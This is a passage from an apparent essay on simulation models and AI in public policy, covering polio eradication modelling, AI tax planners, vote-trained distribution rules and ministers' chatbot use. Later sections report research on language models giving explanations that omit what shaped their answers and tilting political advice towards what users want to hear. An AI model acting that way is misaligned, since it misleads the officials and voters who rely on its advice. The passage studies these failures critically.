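| 80% | 1.2 | about 383,000 |
| 84% | 0.96 | about 4,400 |
| 90% | 0.6 | fewer than one |

The first figure is too high, because people who catch the virus also become immune. But a small cut in vaccination, enough to lower immunity from 84 to 80 per cent, turns a slow decline into an outbreak. More vaccination would end transmission much sooner, and after that a country can spend less.

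Governments are tempted to make the cut because they look at the cost of each remaining case. A $1 billion programme costs $10,000 per case when 100,000 cases remain and $500,000 when 2,000 remain, so it looks most wasteful just before it succeeds. This figure leaves out the cases that vaccination prevents. Thompson and Duintjer Tebbens added this reaction to their model as a delayed feedback loop, in which a high cost per case leads governments to vaccinate less, cases return, and governments then vaccinate more. Over 20 years in the model, this wavering led to higher costs and many more cases than an intensive effort that continued until some time after success.

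They also estimated the cost of steady control in low-income countries over 20 years, counting later spending at a discount:

| Policy | Total cost | Expected paralytic cases |
|---|---|---|
| Routine vaccination only | More than $3.5 billion | About 200,000 a year |
| Enough vaccination to keep cases low | About $10 billion | About 1,500 a year |

Eradication had lower total costs and fewer cases than control, even if achieving it cost several billion dollars more, "as long as it is technically achievable". The result depends heavily on that condition. Suppose control costs $1 billion a year, while eradication costs $2 billion a year until it succeeds and $200 million a year afterwards. Over 20 years, control costs $20 billion. Eradication costs $13 billion if it takes five years and $22 billion if it takes ten. Counting costs over a longer period, or placing a value on each child who avoids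 paralysis, would make eradication worth a longer wait.

Using a separate theoretical model, Barrett and Hoel (2007) found in *Optimal Disease Eradication* that when eradication is feasible, the best policy is either to eradicate or to vaccinate at a low rate, and never to keep up a high rate indefinitely. This supports the case against expensive permanent control, but their model, too, assumes that eradication can succeed.

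### A model built with its users

The main account of the model's use is *Polio Eradicators Use Integrated Analytical Models to Make Better Decisions* (Thompson, Duintjer Tebbens, Pallansch and colleagues, 2015). Thompson and colleagues had reasons to stress the work's influence, since they had entered it for an award, which they won, and the CDC, WHO and the Gates Foundation had funded their research. The dates and decisions are easier to verify than the model's role in them.

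The CDC started the collaboration in late 2001 to work out what vaccination policy countries should adopt after eradication. The first transmission model divided people into 13 states of immunity and infection and 25 age groups, which made 325 stocks, far too many for an official to follow. But each stock counted people in a state that doctors could recognise, and the team tested the model by simulating past outbreaks and discussing the results with polio specialists. For the main policy analysis, the team ran each option 10,000 times for every income group of countries, varying the costs and risks, and published the sensitivity tests. HUD's committee never had such regular contact with the group that modelled Lowell. Mark Pallansch of the CDC said in Niehaus, Niles and colleagues' *Dynamic Modeling Helps Raise $4 Billion Toward Global Polio Eradication* (2016) that both sides had a lot to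 learn.

GPEI leaders also asked a narrower question, how countries should respond to outbreaks, and the team simulated about 18,000 combinations of policies and responses. In the simulations, starting vaccination sooner reduced cases even when the first round reached fewer children. The reason is easy to follow. If infections double every three weeks, a campaign that starts three weeks earlier faces half as many. The team presented the finding in 2005, and the following year the World Health Assembly, in which WHO's member countries vote, adopted a resolution on faster responses. By 2010 new laboratory procedures had cut the time needed to confirm a case from 42 days to 21. This is good evidence that practice changed, though it doesn't show how many cases the change prevented.

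Decision-makers heard the comparison between eradication and control before the journal published it. In February 2007 WHO's director-general, Margaret Chan, called an urgent meeting of the initiative's partners and told them that every option for control would cost more than finishing eradication. "In other words, getting the job done is your best buy," she said. She left out the condition that eradication must be achievable. Bruce Aylward, who ran the programme at WHO, told the news site SciDev.Net in *Polio eradication cheaper than control* (2007) that failure could leave up to four million children paralysed over 20 years. That figure is the model's 200,000 a year multiplied by 20.

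A later analysis by the same team estimated that the initiative would bring net benefits of $40–50 billion between 1988 and 2035. Rotary used the figure in its fundraising, and the partners used the team's results in the economic case that donors saw at a 2013 summit, which raised $4 billion. The advice suited organisations that already wanted to eradicate polio, much as World3 suited the Club of Rome. The donors had more reason to be surprised, since they were being advised to spend more on a disease that had almost disappeared.

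Thompson and Duintjer Tebbens wrote in *Using system dynamics to develop policies that matter* (2008) that playing down the model and concentrating on policy questions had helped people use the results. Alfeld had drawn the same lesson from Massachusetts. With polio, though, specialists at the CDC and other modellers could still examine the basis for the answers. Thompson and Kalkowska's *Review of poliovirus modeling performed from 2000 to 2019* (2020) describes three groups that worked largely independently for the initiative and sometimes gave conflicting advice. Officials could treat agreement between the groups as some evidence for the advice, although all three used the initiative's data.

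### What happened to polio

India provided the best early test. The 2007 paper simulated polio transmission in northern India, which some experts doubted could be stopped, and found that more intensive vaccination would stop it. India stepped up its campaigns that year and recorded its last indigenous case in January 2011. The forecast was right, but India also introduced more effective vaccine formulations during those years, so its success doesn't confirm every part of the model.

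The withdrawal of one vaccine went less well. The oral polio vaccine contains a weakened live virus that can occasionally spread in poorly vaccinated populations and regain its ability to paralyse. The team therefore advised countries to stop using the oral vaccine after eradication, and to stop together, because virus from a country still using it could start outbreaks in a neighbour that had stopped. Countries withdrew the type 2 component in 2016, after the wild type 2 virus had been eradicated. *An economic analysis of poliovirus risk management policy options for 2013–2052* (Duintjer Tebbens, Pallansch and colleagues, 2015) had forecast a high probability of at least one outbreak after withdrawal of the oral vaccine, and type 2 outbreaks followed in multiple countries. The forecast was correct, but "at least one" was easy to meet, and policymakers need to know how many outbreaks there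 will be and whether countries can stop them.

Wild polio is still endemic in Afghanistan and Pakistan. Afghanistan had confirmed 42 cases by late October 2026, twice its total for 2025, according to Xinhua's *Afghanistan registers 6 new polio cases* (2026). Pakistan reported its 12th case of the year on 4 December. Xinhua's *Pakistan reports 12th polio case of 2026* (2026) adds that insecurity had kept vaccinators from some children in Bannu, the district with four of those cases. The model can show the effect of vaccinating more children, but not whether vaccinators will be able to reach them.

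Meanwhile, the initiative cut its budget from $1.1 billion in 2025 to $786 million in 2026, according to Devex's *Global polio coalition braces for 30% budget cut*. That is about $15 million for each of the 54 wild cases reported, although the money also pays for work on vaccine-derived outbreaks. Thompson and Duintjer Tebbens warned against this kind of ratio. GPEI (2025) described some of the cuts as targeted according to risk. The initiative still faced a $1.7 billion funding gap for its strategy up to 2029.

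The events of 2026, a budget cut followed by more cases, are not a clear example of the wavering commitment in the model. Reuters' *Ending polio still possible, health officials say, as funding cut by 30%* (2025) attributes the shortfall mainly to a general retreat from foreign aid by the United States and other donors, not to polio's cost per case. Afghan officials blame the rise in cases on the return of refugees from Pakistan. Cuts in vaccination could still make matters worse, whatever the reason for them.

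The 20 years covered by the 2007 comparison are almost over, and the world has not yet eradicated polio. It has in effect paid for low-case control, with far fewer wild cases in recent years than the 1,500 a year in the model. The 2025 budget alone was about a ninth of the $10 billion that the paper estimated for 20 years of such control, though inflation and discounting make this a rough comparison. Continuing the eradication effort may still be cheaper than giving up, because cases could return in large numbers. To find out, donors would need a new estimate of how long eradication will take in Afghanistan and Pakistan and how likely it is to fail.

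## Policies designed by AI inside simulated societies

The polio team scored thousands of policies that people had devised, but a learning system can also devise policies itself. The usual method is reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions partly at random, receives a numerical reward, and gradually makes the better-rewarded actions more likely. If the actions are tax rates and the reward measures how well a simulated economy is doing, the program is searching for a tax policy.

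The search is difficult because people change how much they work when taxes change. In *The AI Economist*, Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2020) dealt with this by having simulated workers and a tax planner learn at the same time. Most of the team worked at the software company Salesforce.

### Four workers and a tax planner

The workers move around a small map, gather wood and stone, trade them, and build houses for coins. The most skilled worker earns 22.2 coins per house and the least skilled 11.3. A worker's reward rises with its coins and falls with its effort, and each extra coin adds less than the one before. A run lasts ten tax years. Each year the planner sets a tax rate for each of seven income brackets, and at year's end the program collects the tax and shares it equally among the workers. The planner can see what the workers own but not how skilled they are.

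The planner's reward is equality multiplied by productivity. Productivity is the total number of coins. Equality is 1 if everyone has the same amount and 0 if one worker has everything. With four workers, the definition in the paper simplifies to:

equality × productivity = total coins − (sum of the gaps between all pairs of workers) ÷ 3

Suppose the workers end up with 100, 100, 200 and 400 coins. The total is 800, the six gaps add up to 1,000, and the score is about 467. If the richest worker earned another 1,000 coins and kept them all, the total would be 1,800, the gaps would add up to 4,000, and the score would still be 467. As long as the workers stay in the same order, an extra coin adds these amounts:

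| Who gets the coin | Added to the score |
|---|---|
| Poorest worker | 2 |
| Second poorest | 1.33 |
| Second richest | 0.67 |
| Richest | 0 |

Multiplying equality by productivity gives no weight to what the richest worker keeps. That worker's prosperity raises the score only through the tax they pay and what they buy from others. The score also leaves out effort, so a coin counts the same however hard someone worked for it. Many people would accept these value judgements, but few would notice them in the phrase "equality times productivity", which sounds like an even compromise.

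### The schedule it found

In the journal version, *The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2022), the planner set its highest tax rates on income between 39 and 160 coins and its lowest on the brackets either side, from 9 to 39 and from 160 to 510. One coin stands for $1,000, so the highest rates fell on middle and upper-middle incomes by American standards. Real tax systems seldom look like this. In *Deep mechanism design*, a review co-written by a member of the AI Economist team, Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues (2025) note that the original study's rates exceeded 50 per cent at every income and reached 80 per cent for lower earners, and they doubt that voters would accept this. The least skilled workers still came out ahead, because they received an equal share of the revenue.

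The main comparison was with a formula that the economist Emmanuel Saez published in 2001. It gives the best tax rate at each income level:

rate = (1 − G) ÷ (1 − G + α × e)

G is the weight society gives to an extra coin for people above that income, relative to the average. α reflects how many people earn about that much compared with how many earn more. The elasticity, e, is the percentage by which income rises when people keep 1 per cent more of each extra coin. If G is 0.25 and α is 2, an elasticity of 0.87 gives a rate of 30 per cent, and one of 3 gives 11 per cent.

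Zheng and colleagues first tried the planner in a simple economy where 100 workers decide once how much to work and do not affect one another. The formula is known to be right for that economy, which made it a good test of the learning method, and the planner arrived at nearly the same rates. In the economy with trading, the planner's score beat the formula's by 16 per cent in the 2020 version, and by 12 per cent with four workers and 8.6 per cent with ten in the 2022 version. On one of the maps, though, the planner did not do reliably better than ordinary US federal tax rates.

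The planner beat the formula partly because the workers trade. The formula assumes that one person's response to a tax does not affect anyone else's income. In the simulation, a higher rate on income between 204 and 510 coins led the best builder to buy less wood and stone. Prices fell, and the two least skilled workers earned less, although their own incomes never reached that bracket. Standard statistical methods gave an elasticity of about 0.87, but the formula worked best with a value of about 3. An economist could look for this effect in real markets without accepting the rest of the simulation.

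The workers also learned to reduce their tax bills. Suppose the rate is 60 per cent on the first 100 coins and 20 per cent above that. Someone who earns 100 coins in each of two years pays 120 in tax, while someone who earns 200 in one year and nothing in the next pays 80. The most skilled workers learned to concentrate their income in this way without being programmed to. The planner's schedule still raised the most revenue despite these losses.

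### Which assumptions carry it

Zheng and colleagues wrote in 2020 that their approach "does not make use of economic modeling assumptions". This is true of the planner, which starts with no economics built in, but the simulated world it learns in is made of assumptions. Workers' skills never change, so high taxes cannot discourage anyone from training. Nobody can hide income or leave. Migration drove most of the results in Forrester's city, and if the richest worker could move to another map, the planner would probably have to tax more cautiously.

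Zheng and colleagues found that the tax schedule depended heavily on the layout of the map. Repeated runs in the same setting gave similar schedules, but different settings gave very different ones. On some maps, only one half had wood, and water kept the workers from crossing. If the two most skilled workers were in the half with wood, the planner taxed income between 204 and 510 coins at a lower rate than income below 84 coins. If they were in the other half, it did the reverse. The researchers regard this as evidence that the method adapts, which is fair. But a finance minister would need to know which map resembles the country, and none of the maps was based on a real country. The researchers also say that they cannot explain the schedules intuitively, so the minister could not judge the advice by its reasoning instead.

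A longer search would not solve this problem, because the errors that matter are differences between the simulation and a real economy, and these are the same in every run. The team averaged results over many runs, so the optimizer's curse is unlikely to explain the planner's advantage inside the simulation.

### The trial with people

The 2020 version also reports a trial with paid volunteers in the United States. Groups of four played five-minute games under four tax systems: no tax, US federal rates, the Saez formula and a schedule from the AI planner. Zheng and colleagues removed trading because they could not build a trading screen that people found usable. They also divided the income brackets by three because people produced less than the simulated workers.

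In 51 games with 58 players, the AI's schedule did about as well on equality times productivity as the Saez formula and the federal rates, and was reliably better only than having no tax. In another 60 games, it beat all three alternatives on a measure that gives more weight to poorer players' welfare. The 16 per cent advantage over the formula did not reappear. The trial had no trading, so it could not test the most interesting explanation for that advantage, which is that taxing the best builder lowers the price of wood.

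The players also blocked one another's access to wood and stone, which the simulated workers had not learned to do. The researchers discarded 14 of the 125 games because the players produced fewer than 1,000 coins in total. This was reasonable because many of these games had connection faults, but a tax that made people give up would also have produced low totals.

Zheng and colleagues did not recommend the schedule for any real economy. A follow-up, *Building a Foundation for Data-Driven, Interpretable, and Robust Policy Design* (2021), repeated the warning.

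### A rule trained on votes

The AI Economist's researchers chose its objective themselves. At the AI company DeepMind, Koster, Balaguer and colleagues tried to avoid making that choice by rewarding their AI for winning votes. Their paper, *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022), used an investment game with four players and ten rounds. In each round, one player receives 10 coins and the other three receive equal amounts of 10 coins or fewer. Each player decides how much to put into a common fund, which grows by 60 per cent, and a rule determines how to divide it.

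Suppose the rich player has 10 coins and contributes 5, while the others have 2 each and contribute everything. The fund grows from 11 coins to 17.6. Three familiar rules divide it as follows:

| Rule | Rich player receives | Each other player receives | Rich player ends with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 4.4 | 4.4 | 9.4 |
| In proportion to coins contributed | 8.0 | 3.2 | 13.0 |
| In proportion to the fraction of one's own coins contributed | 2.5 | 5.0 | 7.5 |

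The rich player would end up with at least 10 coins by contributing nothing, so the first and third rules give that player a reason to stop contributing. The second rule sustains contributions but preserves the inequality. A popular rule has to avoid both problems.

Because training an AI on live players would have taken too long, Koster and colleagues trained neural networks to imitate people's play, using about 4,000 records from pilot games. The AI searched for the rule that would win the most votes from these imitation players. New groups of people then played ten rounds under the AI's rule and ten under a rival rule, and voted on which to play again for money.

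| Rival | Votes for the AI's rule |
|---|---|
| Equal shares | 66.2% |
| In proportion to coins contributed | 60.8% |
| In proportion to the fraction contributed | 54.5% |
| A rule trained on perfectly rational players | 57.2% |
| Human referees | 62.4% |

The AI's rule mostly rewarded players for the fraction of their own coins they contributed, but it returned almost nothing to anyone who put in less than about half. Its weakest result came when inequality was greatest, with 10 coins for one player and 2 for each of the others. In that version it got 47.4 per cent of the votes against the third familiar rule, which is not reliably different from an even split. The human referees were 61 former players with about an hour's training, and they competed in only one of the unequal versions of the game.

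The fourth row of the table is relevant to the AI Economist, whose workers also learned only to maximise their own rewards. When Koster and colleagues replaced the imitation players with players that did the same, the AI learned to give most of the fund to the three poorer players. Real people responded differently from these rational players. The rich player soon stopped contributing, and everyone lost out, including the poorer players. When all four started with equal amounts, the rule trained on rational players was about as popular as the one trained on imitation players. So assuming that players were rational did harm mainly where there was inequality to correct, which is where governments would want to use such a system.

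This study is better evidence than the tax trial because thousands of people tested the rule and nobody removed the main feature of the game. The rule is also easy to explain, since the researchers deliberately gave the AI no memory of earlier rounds. But the players received their starting coins at random, and people who believe they earned their wealth may vote differently. Players learned each rule by playing under it and did not know that an AI had designed one of them. A majority vote can also harm a minority. The rich player in the game could resist by withholding money, but a small group in a real country may have nothing to withhold. Koster and colleagues say that their results do not support "AI government".

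Tacchetti and colleagues' review describes a circular problem with this method. The AI needs a good model of how people behave under its rule, but nobody has yet lived under that rule. A later project began with a random rule, collected votes, trained a new rule, tried it on new people and repeated the process. After about seven rounds, its rule was more popular than strong rules designed by people. Repeating the process is practical in a 20-minute game, but a country cannot change its tax system seven times to collect training data. In 2025 the review still described the field as largely at the proof-of-concept stage.

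### Language models as planners and citizens

Recent projects have replaced the specially trained networks with language models. In *TaxAgent* (2025), a language model sets the taxes and gets better results than the Saez formula in the project's own simulation. *LLM Economist* (2025) uses language models for both the planner and 100 workers, whose descriptions draw on US census data. These workers are more varied than four builders on a map, but their skills are still fixed, and the same fairly small model plays all of them. If that model is wrong about how people respond to a tax, all 100 workers may make the same mistake, so their responses can't be treated as independent answers to a survey.

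Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2026), in *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions*, used a language model to judge policies against harms from AI in the media. For political manipulation, members of the public had suggested 31 measures, such as making publishers disclose their use of AI. These can be combined in more than two billion ways. A search program picked combinations, and a language model rewrote short stories about the harm as if those measures were in force. A model matched to the ratings of ordinary people then scored how serious the harm still seemed. The total score was:

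score = α × reduction in harm − β × cost + γ × public support

With equal weights, the search chose a few cheap and popular measures. When harm had the most weight, it chose many more. Barnett and colleagues present this as useful because policymakers can see what follows from different priorities. It is, and publishing the weights is better than giving a single score whose implications are hard to see. But the harm term measures how harmful a story seems, which depends partly on how convincingly the language model describes the policy working, and the researchers estimated the costs themselves. They recommend the results as a starting point for discussion, and the evidence does not support much more than that.

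### A simulated crowd that officials used

One simulation of this kind has already influenced decisions. *What Makes LLM Agent Simulations Useful for Policy Practice?* (Li, Das and Shirado, 2025) describes 16 months of work with a university's emergency team. The researchers first simulated 100 students spreading rumours online during a lockdown. The team members did not trust this simulation because they could not compare its rumours with real ones. The researchers therefore switched to simulating the graduation ceremony, which happens every year and anyone can watch.

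The officials improved the simulation by pointing out that everyone in it walked at the same speed, although some people would need ramps. Leaving out family and friends was a bigger omission, which became clear from watching the real ceremony in May 2025. They made up more than half of those present, and the worst crowding occurred where students went to look for them. The researchers rebuilt the simulation with nearly 13,000 people, including families. A language model decided where each person wanted to go and what they said, while ordinary rules controlled their movement.

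The officials agreed that the new version resembled a normal ceremony. One said this "gives us some baseline trust", and they then simulated severe weather and bomb threats. In the severe-weather runs, moving the volunteers who direct the crowd made little difference, but opening an unused exit in the north-west corner cut the time to evacuate 80 per cent of people by 23 per cent. The university started a feasibility review of the exit. The team also adopted separate procedures for different emergencies and trained volunteers to guide distant groups as well as nearby ones.

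#### Does trust carry over?

Li and colleagues call this a "trust bootstrap". It is partly justified, because some parts of the simulation are the same on a normal day and in an emergency. The stadium has the same aisles, and a narrow passage will still slow people down. The result for the new exit depends heavily on these parts, and officials can check it roughly without the simulation. If the exits were the only bottleneck, cutting the time by 23 per cent would require about 30 per cent more people to leave each minute. Counting people through a similar gate would show whether one extra exit could handle that increase.

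The normal ceremony shows much less about how frightened people behave. Suppose that in one version of the simulation, families walk straight out during a bomb threat, and in another, half of them turn back to look for their children. If both versions produce the same normal day, a perfect match with the real one is no reason to prefer either. Lowell's records had the same kind of gap.

The match was also weaker evidence than it sounds. The researchers rebuilt the simulation after watching the May ceremony, and the officials then judged it partly by its resemblance to that ceremony. Predicting the crowding at the following year's ceremony would have been a harder test. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they never observed people under threat and did not test whether the new procedures make anyone safer. They suggest checking whether the training changes what volunteers do in drills, which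 the university could find out fairly soon.

The officials mostly acted in proportion to this evidence. Training volunteers is cheap and would be sensible even if the simulation were wrong, and the new exit went to a separate review. The team took a greater risk when it dropped an official's suggestion for another exit behind the stage, because nobody is likely to discover it if that was a mistake. The simulation had rated that exit less efficient than the north-west one.

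#### The case for strict conditions

Luo, Arora and Guirado (2026), in *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy*, a paper from April 2026, would require more before such a simulation could influence policy. They argue that nobody can validate forecasts of this kind simply by measuring their accuracy, because the alternatives that a government rejects never happen. They also worry about misuse. A simulated crowd that helps officials plan an evacuation could help an attacker plan to cause the most harm. They propose three conditions:

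- Officials should not treat simulations of marginalised groups as neutral technical findings.
- The people whom a simulation represents should help to design it, check it and interpret the results.
- Someone identifiable should be responsible for each important choice, the organisation that commissions a simulation should not control its validation, and people affected should have a way to challenge its use.

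The graduation project only partly meets these conditions. The officials recorded their use of the simulation in official reports, but the design work involved mainly five staff members, and the researchers who built the simulation also led the checking. Asking a few wheelchair users and parents to review it would have taken little effort, and they might have noticed sooner that ramps and families were missing.

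Independent validation is the most valuable of these requirements. Keepin had not built the model in the IIASA energy study, but he found the study's weaknesses because he could examine the files. Luo and colleagues take the participation requirement too far when they count any disagreement between a simulation and a community's own account as a failure of the simulation. People know a great deal about their own lives, but they can be wrong about the combined effect of what everyone does, as the players in the beer game were. A disagreement should therefore lead to an investigation of whether the simulation is wrong.

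The conditions a simulation should meet depend on its use. A university can simulate two exits, try the better one, and close it again if it doesn't work. A simulation of how immigrants would respond to losing a benefit is harder to check, and acting on a wrong result could do much more damage, so it should have to meet all three conditions before it influences a decision.

### Drafting system dynamics models

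Language models can also write models of Forrester's kind. A user describes a problem in ordinary language, and the language model proposes the variables and the links between them. Schoenberg and colleagues (2025), in *How Well Can AI Build SD Models?*, tested 11 language models on turning a written description into a diagram of causes and on following the user's instructions about what to include. The best model scored about 93 per cent overall. Another, GPT-4o, found all the links but had trouble with the direction of some effects when the text described things decreasing. In "fewer jobs mean fewer newcomers", for example, jobs and newcomers rise and fall together. A program that reads them as moving in opposite directions makes the same kind of error as the plus sign in the invented town.

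Newer language models probably make fewer such slips. But these tests count an answer as correct when it matches the text, so a language model could get full marks for reproducing a false theory of housing. The tests also concern diagrams, whereas the advice in the invented town depended on numbers. A quick first draft is still useful to a council that cannot afford a modeller, especially if the council asks for several drafts with different assumptions and compares their advice. The council would then have to find out which assumptions fit the town.

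## Language models as advisers to governments

A city that wanted Forrester's advice needed a modeller, a computer and months of work. An official can now type a question and get a recommendation on almost any policy without telling anyone. AI tax planners are still research projects, but ministers and civil servants already consult chatbots in their ordinary work.

### Known uses and one suspected use

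In March 2025, after a freedom-of-information request, Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology published the questions its minister, Peter Kyle, had asked ChatGPT in his official role. *Plain text copy of Peter Kyle's ChatGPT history* (2025) contains seven questions. Two were about podcasts he might appear on, two were about the meaning of digital inclusion, and two were requests for simple explanations of antimatter and quantum physics. In the only one close to policy, Kyle asked why small and medium-sized British businesses were so slow to adopt AI. ChatGPT listed ten reasons, then suggested remedies such as grants and training programmes. It gave no figures or sources and did not question whether adoption was slow, so a policy based on the list would have relied on an assumption in the minister's question.

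Later requests produced less information. DSIT told one applicant that its other ministers had not used ChatGPT officially. In April 2025 DSIT (2025) confirmed that it held information about four ministers' use of ChatGPT and other AI systems, but withheld it.

Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, told the newspaper Die Zeit that he often spends an hour or two a day with chatbots, mainly Claude. He gives the chatbot loose thoughts, asks for a structure and two or three more ideas, and usually repeats this four or five times. The campaign group AlgorithmWatch then asked his ministry for the prompts he had written in his official capacity. The ministry replied that he had not used chatbots in that capacity. AlgorithmWatch's *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government's Decisions* points out that it is hard to see how organising a minister's thoughts could fall outside his job.

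Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, has deliberately asked AI tools for counterintuitive advice. He said he often used them for a second opinion, with questions such as "should we think the complete opposite?" (Thanh Danh, 2025, *AI in government*). His spokesperson said he did not share sensitive information (UNN, *We didn't vote for ChatGPT*). Neither article links the tools' answers to any decision.

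In the United States, staff of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, used a language model to pick out contracts from the health service for military veterans that were not "directly supporting patient care". DOGE treated these as candidates for cancellation. The law professor Cary Coglianese describes the episode in The Regulatory Review's *Administrative Law and AI’s Overconfidence*. The list apparently included contracts for critical safety equipment. The employee who wrote the code later said, "I would never recommend someone run my code and do what it says." The model had only the wording of the contracts, which didn't show what a hospital would lose if they were cancelled. But the assumption that hospitals could do without these services, or provide them in-house, came from DOGE.

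AlgorithmWatch suspects that the Trump administration took the formula for its April 2025 tariffs from a chatbot, but calls this "admittedly unprovable". Observers worked out that most of the higher rates came from dividing the US trade deficit with a country by US imports from it and halving the result. If the United States bought $100 million of goods from a country and sold it $40 million, the deficit would be $60 million and the tariff 30 per cent. Several chatbots suggested the same approach when people asked how to solve trade deficits, though they warned that it was crude. The match is weak evidence, much weaker than a saved prompt would be, because this is about the simplest way to turn a deficit into a tariff and someone could easily have thought of it without a chatbot.

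Civil servants use chatbots far more than these stories suggest. In summer 2025 Redbox, a chatbot the British government had built for its own staff, had more than 6,000 users and handled 30,000 messages a week. These figures do not separate requests for policy advice from routine tasks such as shortening an email. By October the government was replacing Redbox with commercial products.

### Why 60 parts per billion?

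Coglianese asked ChatGPT about the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) limit for ozone in outdoor air, which is 70 parts per billion. ChatGPT recommended tightening the limit and, when he pressed for a number, wrote that the EPA "should set" it at 60, without expressing any doubt. Other language models gave similar results.

The number is respectable, since the EPA's own scientific advisers recommended a limit between 60 and 70 in 2014. But people have written a great deal since then about which number is right, which makes the model's answer hard to interpret. A language model produces text by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next, based on patterns in existing writing. Supporters of 60 have published both the number and their reasons, so a model can reproduce both without comparing what would happen at 60, 65 and 70. The health studies it mentions may be real even if they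 had no effect on its choice of number.

Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) showed in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* that a model's explanation can leave out what influenced its answer. They gave two models sample questions in which the correct answer was always option A. The models then tended to choose A on new questions, even when it was wrong, and gave plausible arguments for it that did not mention the pattern. Newer models often write out their reasoning before they answer, which makes the reasoning more likely to affect the answer but does not guarantee that it does.

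Anyone who doubted the role of migration in Forrester's city model could switch it off and rerun the model. Officials cannot switch off a reason in a chatbot's answer, but they could tell the chatbot to assume that the main studies it cited were wrong, and ask again. If it still recommended 60 with the same confidence, the number probably did not come from those studies.

#### Whether the EPA could rely on the answer

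Coglianese concludes that the EPA could not lawfully lower the limit based only on ChatGPT's answer. American courts set aside regulations that are "arbitrary and capricious", for instance because the agency ignored an important part of the problem or gave an explanation that contradicts the evidence. The EPA would have to consult an advisory committee, review the health evidence, compare several limits, including the current one, and explain its choice.

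The Supreme Court ruled in 2001 that the EPA may not consider cost when it sets these limits. Most policy advisers would weigh health against cost, but a chatbot that did so here would be pursuing an objective the law does not allow.

Agencies can still use AI in rulemaking. Coglianese quotes an older ruling that an agency may use a computer as long as "ultimate responsibility for the policy decision" stays with the agency. He argues that the EPA could rely on a tool it had shown to perform better than people, and that deliberately refusing to use such a tool would almost certainly be unlawful. An agency can show this for a repeated task by counting mistakes, but the EPA can't do that for the ozone limit because it sets only one for the whole country.

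The legal test is a useful check, but it applies to the record an agency presents, not to where the idea came from. An official could take 60 from ChatGPT and have staff assemble the evidence afterwards. That evidence would still have to survive a legal challenge, so the test should stop an absurd number. It is less likely to stop a number within the range that scientists consider reasonable, and the choice within that range could still have come from a chatbot. Many other uses of chatbots, such as helping a minister organise his thoughts, will never reach a court because few people would sue over them.

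### How well models handle policy evidence

An official might ask a language model to check the claims in a briefing before asking it to choose a policy. Abdurahaman, Puri and colleagues tested this skill for RAND in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Abilities to Process and Understand Technical Policy Reports* (2026). They wrote claims based on policy reports and had models sort them into six categories of truthfulness, which were meant to distinguish problems such as unsupported assertions and partial inaccuracies. The models chose the right category 48 to 54 per cent of the time. Guessing among six equally common categories would be right about 17 per cent of the time, so the models did much better than chance. But an official who used one to classify 20 similar claims should still expect about ten mistakes.

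Mistaking a partly inaccurate claim for an unsupported one is less serious than accepting it as true, but both mistakes lower the score equally. Abdurahaman and colleagues tested basic set-ups and recommended trying newer reasoning models, so the best current systems may do better.

Stanford's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* reports a separate test of 15 models on more than 6,000 claims that the fact-checking organisation PolitiFact had rated on a six-point scale. Leading models did poorly, even with reasoning and web search, but did better when someone selected evidence for them. An official should therefore probably supply the relevant documents instead of asking an open question, although whoever selects the documents then influences the answer.

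Models may be more useful for drafting. RAND's *Could AI Help Improve How Public Policy Is Made* (2025) describes a small pilot in which researchers asked a language model for a plan to reduce violent crime, then had it repeatedly criticise the plan from the viewpoints of several imagined stakeholders and revise it. The researchers judged the result more detailed and closer to the evidence than a plan from a single request. They recommend using such drafts only to start discussion, which seems right given the pilot's size. One model simulates all the stakeholders, as with the workers in *LLM Economist*, so they may all overlook the same thing.

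### What changes the answer

The largest experiment on what influences language models' political advice tested advice to voters, not officials. In *Why Do AI Models Tell Left-Wing Voters to Support the Communist Party*, Miyazaki and Hall (2026) created 36,300 profiles of imaginary voters during Japan's 2026 general election. They varied the voters' sex, region and political views, and asked five models from three companies which party each voter should support.

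A stated view on one policy could change the chance of a particular recommendation by 50 to 98 percentage points, while personal details such as sex changed it by at most 7. Voters presumably want their views to count for more than such details. But all five models tended to recommend the Communist Party to left-wing profiles, even though at least two other parties held equally left-wing positions on several of the issues. Four more powerful models did the same in March 2026.

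Miyazaki and Hall attribute this to what the models could read. The Communist Party puts its newspaper online for free, while major Japanese news organisations block the programs that collect text for AI companies. The models also often classified the party's site as independent journalism. This explanation is plausible but doesn't fit all the details, so something other than the open website probably contributed. Party websites were the main source in 42 per cent of GPT-5 Mini's answers, while both versions of Grok relied most on national newspapers, though they often cited the Communist site too. Yet Grok shifted most strongly towards the Communists when a profile opposed changing the constitution.

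Officials could have a similar problem if a lobby group publishes its reports for free while the best research is behind a paywall. Asking another model might not reveal the problem, since all the models in Japan leaned the same way.

#### The effect of who is asking

People can also change a model's answer by saying who they are. AlgorithmWatch had a language model reply to two emails about AI regulation, one from the office of a centre-left German politician and one from that of Friedrich Merz, the centre-right politician who is now chancellor. Both emails asked what the evidence most strongly supported. The model told the first office that the evidence favoured strong regulation and the second that it favoured caution, with "medium confidence" each time.

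AlgorithmWatch attributes the reversal to the change of politician, but the emails also expressed different worries, the first about powerful companies escaping control and the second about the burden of new rules. The model was instructed to be as helpful as possible to each recipient. The test therefore can't separate the effect of the politician's name from the effect of the worries. Still, the model's verdict on the evidence changed even though it was asked for an "evidence-based" answer.

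Another test varied only the stated source of an argument for nuclear power. The model rated the argument 0.78 out of 1 when it was attributed to a university economics institute, and 0.58 when it was attributed to a foundation that campaigns against nuclear power. The stated reason was that the foundation was unlikely to have said this. That is a reason to check the quotation, but not to think less of the argument. Many people would be more impressed by an argument that had persuaded an opponent.

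AlgorithmWatch presents these as small exploratory tests and notes that similar changes often had no effect. *Artificial intelligence acts as an ‘ideological chameleon’ and may deepen political polarization* (La Banca, 2026) reports on a broader Brazilian study, in which all 21 models tested shifted their responses towards the user's political leanings.

#### Measuring the tilt

In *Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice*, Egorov and Sonin (2026) present a mathematical model of an AI adviser that knows more than its users and aims both to be accurate and to leave them feeling that they are well off. The second aim tilts the advice towards what users would like to believe, and users who don't realise this treat the adviser's agreement as evidence that they are right.

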